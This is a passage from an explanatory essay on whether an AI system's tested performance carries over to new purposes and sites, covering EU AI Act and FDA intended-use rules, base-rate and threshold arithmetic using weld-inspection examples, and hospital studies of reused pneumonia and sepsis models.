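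Who receives the flag also matters. In the Commission's view, a system that monitors workers to help them with their tasks should not be high-risk if it isn't designed to press them for more output and reports possible problems only to them. One of its examples is a courier company whose system detects labelling mistakes and misrouted parcels and informs only the employee in charge, who then corrects the problem. The Commission regards any monitoring of staff there as incidental. Factory A's original use is similar, since the flag leads someone to look at a weld. A screen that showed each welder only their own flags would probably also stay outside the list.

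The other change considered earlier, releasing unflagged welds without inspection, is harder to classify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two rules to the Act. Under the first, an AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component. Under the second, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if its provider calls it quality control. The second rule could seem to cover a model whose output determines which welds go into a car unchecked.

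But a safety component is high-risk only if it is part of a product covered by certain EU product laws and that product needs a third-party assessment. An inspection camera stays in the factory and is not obviously a component of the part it photographs. The system may therefore not become high-risk after the change that could injure someone, although it does after the change that could make someone lose a bonus.

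| Use of the scores at factory A (constructed) | Inside the domain? | Inside the original purpose? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send flagged welds to an inspector | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Release unflagged welds without inspection | Yes | No | Unclear, but probably not |
| Show each welder only their own flags | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Rank welders for a manager | Yes | No | Yes |

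An engineering team cannot use the last column to decide whether to retest. Releasing unflagged welds calls for new performance requirements regardless of the law.

#### Human involvement does not change the classification

Under the draft guidelines, treating the ranking as advice and having a person make every decision about bonuses would not change whether the use is on the list. The European Commission reasons that the only test is whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and that human involvement cannot change the purpose or the area of use. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider that adds oversight meets one obligation but is not exempt from the others.

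The human role can matter at a later step, when a provider seeks an exemption under Article 6(3) of the Act. A provider can exempt a system that falls within a listed use if the system does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing or influencing the human assessment without proper human review, or prepares for an assessment. The provider can point to what people do to show that the system's task is this limited. Sorting school applications by grade level could qualify as procedural. An output that recommends a decision or evaluates the particular case is too influential to count as preparation.

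The exemption could not apply to the ranking in any case, because it excludes all systems that profile people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person's personal aspects, and the Commission mentions performance at work as an example. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. Authorities can check the classification, order corrections, and impose penalties if they find the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

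This reading seems right for a classification rule, since adding a nominal reviewer would otherwise be an easy way to avoid the rule. But the human role still matters to the intended purpose. The definition in Article 3 includes the conditions of use, and a provider may have offered the system on the condition that an inspector examines every weld. A factory that removes the inspector under that condition is no longer using the system for its intended purpose, whether or not the new purpose is on the list.

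### Who becomes responsible for the new purpose

The factory chose to rank its welders, possibly without the vendor's knowledge. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online edition, addresses this by making a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider, with the provider's obligations, in three situations: it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

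The last of these applies to factory A. Its owner would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The owner would also need a quality management system, a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU database. For employment systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. That saves money, but the owner would still have to document how someone else trained a system that the factory bought as a finished product.

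#### What the vendor still owes

Once responsibility passes to the factory, the vendor is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate closely with the factory and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus specified that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. It also made breaches of this duty subject to fines, which for large companies go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

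The list of known failure modes might be the most useful item for factory A. The vendor may already know that dim light raises the false alarm rate. An owner who looked only at average specificity would have to discover this independently.

However, the vendor has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The drafting is odd because this exception covers the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the vendor from its role as provider. The rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documentation, so those are probably the only duties it was meant to remove. One clear sentence from the vendor could leave factory A with all of a provider's duties and no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

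#### When misuse becomes a change of purpose

The Act does not specify how much a deployer must do to change a system's intended purpose. Under Article 3, the intended purpose is what the provider intends, and a use outside it is misuse. Read literally, this means a deployer can misuse a system repeatedly without changing its intended purpose. But under Article 25, a deployer can modify that purpose, so some uses must count as more than misuse.

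CEE Legal Matters raised the problem before the Omnibus changed the dates. In its hypothetical example, Microsoft forbids using Copilot to filter job applications, and someone at a company then uses it to screen CVs. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, called the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

Authorities could read the rule strictly, so that a single afternoon of screening makes the employer a provider, or they could require a decision by the organisation. The second reading fits the word "modify" better, although it gives companies a reason to avoid writing anything down. A written bonus scheme at factory A that refers to the model's scores would be a clear case, but it is doubtful whether a foreman looking up a colleague's flag rate once would qualify. The draft guidelines on classification leave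 the question to separate guidelines on Article 25, which the Commission is preparing.

#### When the rules apply

The Omnibus postponed Article 25 but kept the three situations in which someone becomes a provider. The article will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to safety components and regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The requirements for a high-risk system's instructions and technical documentation start on the same postponed dates. The definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse have applied since 2 February 2025, but they impose no duties themselves.

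The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A factory that became a provider today would have little detailed guidance on how to show that its system is accurate enough.

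The European Union generally applies the Act to high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If factory A starts using a 2026 camera system to rank welders in 2028, it could argue that the system is exempt because only the purpose has changed, not the design. An authority could answer that the system was not high-risk in 2026, so the exemption does not cover it. The authority's argument seems stronger, because the factory's would let a company put any old system to any listed use without the Act applying, but the text does not settle the matter.

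### Intended use in US medical device law

US law has dealt with the same problem for much longer, and it places less responsibility on the user. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes a medical device's intended use, which is its general purpose or function, from its indications for use, which state the disease or condition it diagnoses or treats and in which patients. A manufacturer can sometimes add an indication without creating a new intended use, such as by extending a measurement to a similar group of patients. But most moderate-risk devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device, and a device with a new intended use cannot take that route.

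The evidence for intended use depends on the decision the FDA is making. To determine substantial equivalence, the statute directs the FDA to rely on the manufacturer's proposed labelling. When the FDA enforces the law against a product already on sale, it applies its regulation on intended uses (21 CFR 801.4), under which intended use depends on "objective intent". The FDA can infer this intent from claims and advertising, as in the EU, but also from the product's design or the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Since a 2021 revision, the regulation has specified that a company does not intend an unapproved use of an authorised device merely because it knows that health care providers use the device that way.

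An intended use can cover how people use a system's output as well as what the system does. Under the FDA's regulation for radiological triage software (21 CFR 892.2080), the software notifies clinicians of scans that may be urgent. It does not remove any scan from the reading queue, and the normal standard of care continues for every patient. This is close to the original purpose at factory A, where the flags set the order of work and an inspector still sees every weld. A hospital that stopped having radiologists read the unflagged scans would be using the same software on the same images outside its intended use.

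The manufacturer could not promote this practice without new authorisation. The hospital's position is different because section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects the authority of health care practitioners to use a legally marketed device for any condition or disease, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Such "off-label" use is common and does not by itself make a doctor a manufacturer. The main checks on it are professional standards, malpractice law and the hospital's own rules.

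This arrangement relies on a clinician to judge whether a use suits the patient, so it fits a single prescription better than a hospital-wide setting that determines which scans go unread. No clinician considers the individual patient under such a setting, so it is doubtful that the protection was meant to cover it. Under EU law, a deployer's moving a system into a listed use would at least raise the question of who has taken over the provider's duties. In the US, an off-label use can spread through many hospitals without anyone having a duty to repeat the manufacturer's tests for the new role.

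### Narrow purposes and predictable uses

Testing requires a narrow purpose. "Flag welds on bare steel for inspection by a qualified person" specifies a population, what counts as an error and how to tell which errors matter. "Image analysis for manufacturing" specifies none of these, so nobody can measure how well a system performs at it. A provider responsible for every conceivable use could never finish testing, and the deployer often knows more about the actual use. It therefore seems fair to require a factory that invents a ranking to show that the ranking works.

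But a provider can also use a narrow purpose to avoid responsibility for what it expects customers to do. The vendor in the example knows that its log contains names and that managers like league tables. By writing "not for the assessment of staff", it keeps the customers who want such tables without paying to make them fair, and the welders, who had no part in the wording, bear the consequences.

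For high-risk systems, such a sentence is not enough under the AI Act. The provider can test for one purpose, but Article 9 requires it to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable misuse that may create risks. US law has a narrower version of this idea. If the FDA finds it reasonably likely that people will use a device for something its labelling does not mention, and that this could cause harm, it can require a statement about that use in the labelling before it clears the device.

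Articles 9 and 13 apply only to high-risk systems, and the weld-inspection system in the example probably isn't one. The duty to consider misuse therefore doesn't apply where a customer can most easily turn an ordinary product into a high-risk one. If a customer does this, Article 25 makes the customer responsible, and the vendor's exclusion may cancel its duty to help. A provider that advertises the forbidden use breaks the requirement that all sales materials agree with each other, but one that says nothing and lets customers discover the use does not.

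The Omnibus takes a stricter approach to one narrow subject. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned providers from supplying AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems with that intended purpose. It also covers systems for which such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, if the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the predictable use, and a disclaimer is not enough. The provider must also correct any misuse that it observes or that others report.

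Almost any record of work can be used to judge the worker, so requiring every product to prevent such use might stop factories from keeping logs they need to trace a faulty part. But where prevention is easy, vendors can reasonably be expected to do more than add a sentence to the manual. The weld vendor could store a station number instead of a name, keep the export function from sorting by person, and show personal flags only to the welder concerned. These measures would make casual misuse harder, but a determined manager could still identify welders by matching the time of each weld with the shift rota.

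## How much of the measured performance carries over?

The owner of factory B has the figures from factory A's tests and wants to know which will still hold at B. The owner can calculate part of the answer using only B's defect rate and the cost of each kind of error. The rest requires data from B, as hospitals have learned by reusing prediction models that had performed well elsewhere.

### Fewer defects mean more false alarms

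The fall from one real alarm in two at A to one in twelve at B follows from a general formula. The share of flagged welds that are defective is the positive predictive value, or PPV. If π is the share of all welds that are defective,

PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The share of alarms that are real is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%, at A and 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%, at B. For half of B's alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall from 990 a day to 90, which would require a specificity of about 99.1%.

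Meanwhile, the welds that the model passes look better at B. In every 10,000 welds, A has 100 missed defects among 8,200 unflagged welds (1.2%), and B has 10 among 8,920 (0.1%). A manager at B could truthfully say that 99.9% of the passed welds are good, but that figure is mostly due to the welders, since 99% of B's welds are good before anyone inspects them.

### Correcting a score for a new defect rate

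Many models give each weld a score between 0 and 1 and flag any weld that scores above a cut-off. The scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 welds with a score of 0.7 are defective. The scores of a model calibrated at A will be wrong at B, because they reflect A's defect rate.

The correction is simplest in odds, the probability of a defect divided by the probability of no defect:

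odds at B = odds at A × [π_B / (1 − π_B)] ÷ [π_A / (1 − π_A)]

The odds that a random weld is defective are 1 to 9 at A and 1 to 99 at B, so the correction divides the odds for every weld by 11. A score of 0.5 is odds of 1, which become 1/11, or a probability of 0.083. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.45. The correction keeps the welds in the same order, so the model gets no better or worse at telling good welds from bad.

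Like the one-in-twelve figure, this holds only if defective welds at factory A look like defective welds at factory B, and good welds at A look like good welds at B. If A's defects were mostly large pores and B's are mostly hairline cracks, the formula gives the wrong number.

The correction also needs B's true defect rate, which somebody has to measure by inspecting a random sample of welds, because estimating it from the model's own flags is risky. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, the model flags a share 0.1 + 0.8π of all welds, so one could count the flags and solve for the defect rate π. But if the true rate is 1% and B's lighting has lowered specificity to 88%, the model flags 12.8% of the welds, and the calculation gives a defect rate of 3.5%.

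### Setting the alarm threshold from the cost of errors

Suppose a weld has probability p of being defective. Let C_FN be the extra cost of passing a defective weld and C_FP the extra cost of flagging a good one. Passing the weld then costs p × C_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

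| Use of the flag (constructed) | Costlier error | Flag when the true probability exceeds | Equivalent cut-off at B on uncorrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector looks at the weld | A miss, 9 times | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| A machine scraps the part, and a later pressure test catches most missed defects | A false alarm, 4 times | 0.80 | 0.98 |

A weld with a 50% chance of being defective gets a flag in the first use but not in the second, although the photograph and the model are the same. A new purpose therefore needs a new threshold even on identical data, and a new site needs one too if nobody corrects the scores. If B kept A's cut-off of 0.1, its inspectors would receive welds with a 1% chance of being defective, no higher than for a weld picked at random.

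The 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity therefore describe the model at one threshold. If factory A stored the scores from its tests, its engineers can recalculate both figures for any other threshold without taking another photograph. To use the recalculated figures at factory B, they would also have to show that the stored scores are typical of those the model would produce there.

Estimating the costs is usually harder than doing the algebra. *Valuing diagnostic AI* (2025), a proposal on how insurers should pay for diagnostic software, uses a simple method. For every 1,000 cases, it counts the expected misses and false alarms with and without the software, multiplies each by its average cost, and sets the break-even fee equal to the savings. This method may be good enough for rework and scrap, but people will disagree about what cost to assign to an injury.

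### Functional trustworthiness

The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA has tried to turn these considerations into something an outside auditor can check. The first version of its audit catalogue, published with researchers in Linz in 2021, covered only low-risk applications that learn from labelled examples (Winter, Eder and colleagues, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which is built around "functional trustworthiness". This requires a statistical definition of the system's domain, minimum performance requirements that reflect the risks, and a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain.

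The definition of the domain has three parts. Two cover how the data arise in practice and the technical conditions for capturing them, such as camera settings. These resemble an operational design domain (ODD). The third is a sampling strategy, which most ODDs lack. It must be detailed enough for a third party to draw new samples and repeat the evaluation.

Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts, 80% of which are blue and 20% red. If testers pick parts at random, the system can score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If they test equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the system gets at least 60% of the red parts right. A company that wants to use the system on its own machine can't interpret "80% accurate" without knowing how the testers chose the parts.

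For factory B, a random sample would be the right way to predict how many alarms inspectors will face each day. A sample with extra aluminium would better show whether the model can judge aluminium at all. The engineers can then weight the results by how common each metal is, as Wiesbrock does with cats and dogs.

The minimum requirements come from the business case and any legal duties, and a risk analysis then refines them. The test assumes that the system falls short of a requirement, and the system passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the system gets 94 of 100 cases right. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time, so the system fails at the usual 5% limit. With 188 of 200 right, the observed accuracy is still 94%, but that probability falls to 3.2% and the system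 passes.

An independent test set contains no training images, and Schweighofer and colleagues say that even the developers should have no chance to inspect it. Common faults they found in real audits included poor domain definitions, missing checks for drift, and leakage between the training and test sets. At factory A, leakage could be as simple as two photographs of the same weld, one in each set.

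The scheme's weak point is that people still write the domain definition in ordinary language. Schweighofer and colleagues admit this and say the text covers whatever an "average informed user" would take it to cover, a standard like the average consumer in product liability law. Two competent auditors could read "bare steel" differently and draw different samples, but a written sampling strategy at least lets them discover that they disagree.

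### How many cases a test needs

If a system has an error rate p, the chance that it gets n independent cases all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a limit, testers need enough cases that a system at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting them all right. That takes 299 error-free cases for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. If the system makes one error in the 299-case test, the result is inconclusive, and testers would have needed 473 cases with only that error to show the same limit.

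At B, a model that passed every weld would have an overall error rate of only 1%, so the requirement should limit the share of defective welds that the model misses. The 299 cases must therefore all be defective welds. B produces about 100 defective welds a day, so collecting enough takes three days, and inspectors have to examine nearly 30,000 welds to find them. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take a month and 300,000 welds.

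The earlier example required a sensitivity of at least 98% at factory B. A model could demonstrate this by catching every defect in a test of 149 defective welds. But a model with a true sensitivity of 99%, which is good enough, would pass this test only 22% of the time. A short test saves the tester work, but a manufacturer that wants to pass should ask for a longer one that allows some misses.

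Small samples are common in practice. A random sample of 400 welds is enough to estimate how much of B's production lies outside the ODD, but it would contain only about four defective welds. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) cite a rule of thumb from medicine that calls for at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer class.

*Artificial Intelligence Model for a Distinction between Early-Stage Gastric Cancer Invasive Depth* (2024) reports a test of its model at a second hospital on 56 images. Only nine showed the deeper kind of tumour, and the model classified seven of them correctly. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 97%, yet the paper concludes that hospitals worldwide could apply the method.

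Testing more conditions also increases the number of cases needed for each one. If a team runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, one per condition, and the model falls short in all ten conditions, it still has a 40% chance of passing at least one test by luck. One simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests, so that each uses a 0.5% level. A condition with a 1% limit on the error rate then needs 528 error-free cases instead of 299.

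### What happened when hospitals reused models

Hospitals provide real cases of transfer, because many run the same model on different patients. Studies of these cases usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC compares one sick patient with one healthy one, it does not depend directly on how common the disease is. It also does not show where to set the threshold.

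#### A model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network at Indiana University. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new images from each of the three sources.

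| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at the other large hospital | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network trained on both sources had AUCs of only 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the networks trained on one source. It appears much better on the combined set, but that advantage may come from recognizing the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so anyone who could tell the two hospitals apart could predict pneumonia without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources.

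To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network did as well at Indiana as on new images from the two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the score on the combined test set rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

Something similar could happen if the weld vendor pooled photographs from factory A and a much cleaner plant. The model could learn to recognise A's camera, which would raise its score on the pooled test. Scoring each plant separately would reveal the problem. Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip fracture model whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52, close to guessing, after researchers matched images with and without fractures on patient characteristics and hospital details such as the scanner.

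In three of the five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse at hospitals they weren't trained on. The two exceptions were the single-source networks at Indiana, but these are weak evidence that performance carries over, because Indiana's 3,807 images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The true AUC of the NIH network there could have been anywhere from 0.64 to 0.81.

#### The first Epic sepsis model

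Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

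The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the study's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the 2,552 with sepsis) who had not received timely antibiotics.

The two measurements used different definitions of sepsis, so the move from one hospital to another may not explain the whole gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in federal quality measures and ignored scores that came after treatment had begun. Singh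 said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The model had learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but Michigan needed it to detect sepsis before doctors did.

In the weld example, this is a new customer with a stricter definition of a defect. Even experts at one site may disagree on the right answer. Van Calster and colleagues report an exercise in which seven radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. An engineer should therefore check that both teams defined a correct answer the same way before comparing their accuracy figures.

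Michigan's result was one of several from outside tests of the first Epic model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in these tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

#### The second Epic sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

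| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Here, the developer's reported performance carried over. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Three of the four sites were within or above that range, and Michigan was just below it. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

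The threshold did not carry over. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch as many cases as Emory caught with 37, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss far more patients than it expected. MetroHealth had the best AUC and specificity but a lower PPV (the share of alerts that were correct) than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth, as in the example of factories A and B. With Oregon's sepsis rate and its own specificity, MetroHealth would have had a PPV of about 50%.

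The model's success is narrower than the AUCs suggest, for two reasons. Every site had first adjusted the model to its own patients, so Wong and colleagues could not say how well it works without that step. On the developer's advice, they also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the share of Michigan's cases caught at the threshold from 60% to about 42%. A blood count is in effect a condition of the model's operational design domain, and how often patients meet it depends on how fast the hospital's laboratory is.

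#### How typical these cases are

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a review of deep learning studies that tested their models on outside data. Most of the models did worse on that data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall problem may be worse than this suggests, since many teams never test on outside data. *From promise to practice* (2025), a review of AI in abdominal radiology, covered more than 220 validation studies and found that fewer than 20% used outside data.

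A model's performance can drop in a new setting even if the model has learned nothing false. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 heart disease models, in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank. A weld inspection model would lose performance for the same reason at a factory that had already removed its worst welds by hand.

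Calibration usually suffers more than ranking. For a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19, tests in 24 groups of patients led researchers to expect an AUC between 0.63 and 0.87 in a new group, and between 0.23 and 1.89 times as many deaths as the model predicted. The same can happen over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, ranked patients about equally well in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.85. But it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die at the start of that period, when 4.1% did, and 7.6% at the end, when 2.8% did, so a surgeon who told patients their predicted risk would by then have greatly overstated it.

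### Should every site run its own test?

If performance varies this much, a good result at another hospital may be weak evidence of how a model will perform at a new site, as Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) conclude in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. External validation means testing a model on patients from a place or period that did not supply the training data. Researchers often choose the outside data because it is available, not because it resembles data from the places that will use the model. Youssef and colleagues want each site to test the model on its own patients before deployment and again at intervals.

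They also question whether a model should work everywhere. Many models use information about the hospital's operations as well as the patient's body. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would ask how, given the differences in patients, care and record-keeping. Their procedure starts with the site's historical records. The hospital then runs the model in silent mode, recording its predictions without acting on them, and staff use the results to adjust it.

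*From bedside to bench* (2026) defends external validation as essential for any tool that will be used outside the place where it was developed, because such validation tests whether the link between the inputs and the outcome is stable. It agrees that no tool is ever fully validated and that the tests need repeating. Van Calster and colleagues recommend studies across many sites to measure how much performance varies, followed by a local study before a hospital starts using the model. They say that even good results from tens of locations would not guarantee good results at the next one.

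Outside studies are worth keeping because they help a hospital choose among products when it can't test them all. In Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), David Newman of Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres, said he had received 22 emails from AI companies in one day. Sanford tests new products internally, but Newman called the work extremely resource-intensive and hardly sustainable for smaller systems.

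#### What local tests cost

Stanford needed eight to ten months and 115 hours of staff time to audit two models for fairness and reliability, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. That seems too strong, since four systems have now measured the second Epic model in detail, though those were large organisations with research staff.

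Hospitals don't consistently test predictive models on local data. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) argues for local evaluation and cites a study of 2,425 American hospitals in which 61% of those using predictive models checked accuracy on local data and 44% checked for bias. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reported that local testing was more common in hospitals with high operating margins, in multi-hospital systems, and in hospitals that had built their own models. Other hospitals may skip it because of the cost, a lack of technical staff, or a belief that nobody requires it.

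More money would not give small hospitals enough patients to test a tool quickly. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (2025) lists small samples among their difficulties, along with a lack of staff and infrastructure. Suppose a rural hospital treats 1,000 patients a year and 2% develop sepsis. It would need five years to collect 100 cases, and by then its patients, treatments and software might all have changed. If every site must test alone, those with the fewest resources will either go without the tool or use it untested.

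#### Testing centrally

One answer is to test models for many hospitals at once. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Obermeyer (2025) argued that regulators should measure how well a model predicts on unseen, representative data. He expects this to be faster than the FDA's current process and to help small companies enter the market. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, planned a network of independent "assurance labs" to test models this way and monitor them afterwards. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) calls for a nationally representative data infrastructure that would let researchers learn how a tool's effects vary between settings.

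A central test can show whether a model has learned anything useful and how much its performance varies. It could have caught the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals, if the testers had reported each hospital separately. But Michigan could not have learned from a national average that it should set its threshold at 14. Such an average also wouldn't show how long a particular laboratory takes to return a blood count, or how staff will respond to an alert. Angus and colleagues stress that the effect of any such tool depends heavily on that response. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* (2026) reports that the College of American Pathologists already distinguishes verification on curated data from validation with real specimens in the laboratory that will use the system.

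*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) proposes matching the testing to how widely a model will be used and the consequences of its errors, rather than setting a universal minimum. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use could test it on past patients, then on later ones, and then silently, without its output affecting care. Evidence from other institutions becomes important if the tool will be used elsewhere.

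This seems the most sensible position, and the sepsis results suggest how to divide the work. Studies across many sites can establish that the ranking is sound, which takes the most cases and expertise. Each site then counts its own cases and alerts and sets its own threshold. This is less work than a full audit, but it isn't trivial. A site that measured a sensitivity of 60% on 100 sepsis cases could only place the true value between about 50% and 70%. If the site also adjusts the model, it needs to set aside some cases to test the adjusted version.

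Factory B could do all this within a week. The model would score every weld for three days with its output hidden, while inspectors examined all 30,000. About 300 would be defective, enough to estimate the model's sensitivity to within about three percentage points. The owner should do this before anyone relies on the flags. Once inspectors look only at flagged welds, they can still count false alarms but no longer find the defects the model misses. They would have to examine about 890 unflagged welds to find one. A small workshop that makes 100 welds a day would need ten months of complete inspection to collect as many defects. It will have to rely mostly on results from other factories, and it has good reason to keep its inspector.

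## What must be settled anew about the people who use the system?

The tests at factory B measure the model, but a flag keeps a defective weld out of a product only if somebody acts on it. Suppose B's line operators check each flagged weld, can dismiss the flag, and release everything else. The model flags 90 of the day's 100 defective welds. If the operators dismiss 30% of those true alarms, they stop 63 defective welds and let 27 through, in addition to the 10 that the model missed. The combined detection rate is then 63%, although the model's sensitivity is still 90%.

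More generally, let s be the model's sensitivity, a the share of true alarms that people act on, and u the share of the model's missed defects that people find by themselves. Then

combined detection rate = s × a + (1 − s) × u

Nobody at factory B looks at unflagged welds, so u is zero. At factory A, an inspector examines every weld. Suppose the inspector finds 80% of defects without help, and the defects the model misses are no harder to see than the rest. If the inspector accepts every true alarm and stays alert, the combined rate is 98%. If the inspector relaxes when there is no flag and finds only 40% of the missed defects, the rate falls to 94%. If the inspector stays alert but dismisses 30% of true alarms, the rate falls to 71%, below the 80% the inspector finds without the model.

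Both a and u depend on who does the work and how, so B's owner can't copy them from A's test report.

### Why "a human in the loop" is not a job description

Many AI policies require a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in an automated decision. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers first need to know what they want the person for. The paper distinguishes nine roles, and one person can have several.

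In a corrective role, the person improves the output by catching errors, adjusting for an unusual situation or counteracting bias. In a resilience role, they take over or shut the system down when it fails. In a justificatory role, they give reasons for a decision. A dignitary role exists because people may find it degrading for a machine alone to decide about them, and an accountability role gives the public someone to hold responsible. The remaining roles are to stand in for human values, slow a process down, preserve a job (the "warm body" role) and help other people deal with the system.

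People in these roles are all humans in the loop, but they need different things. An inspector who corrects flags needs a clear photograph, enough time and the authority to disagree. Someone whose job is to stop the line when the camera fails needs an alarm and a stop button, but not the photographs. A supervisor who signs the daily quality report is accountable for it but may have no way to find errors in it.

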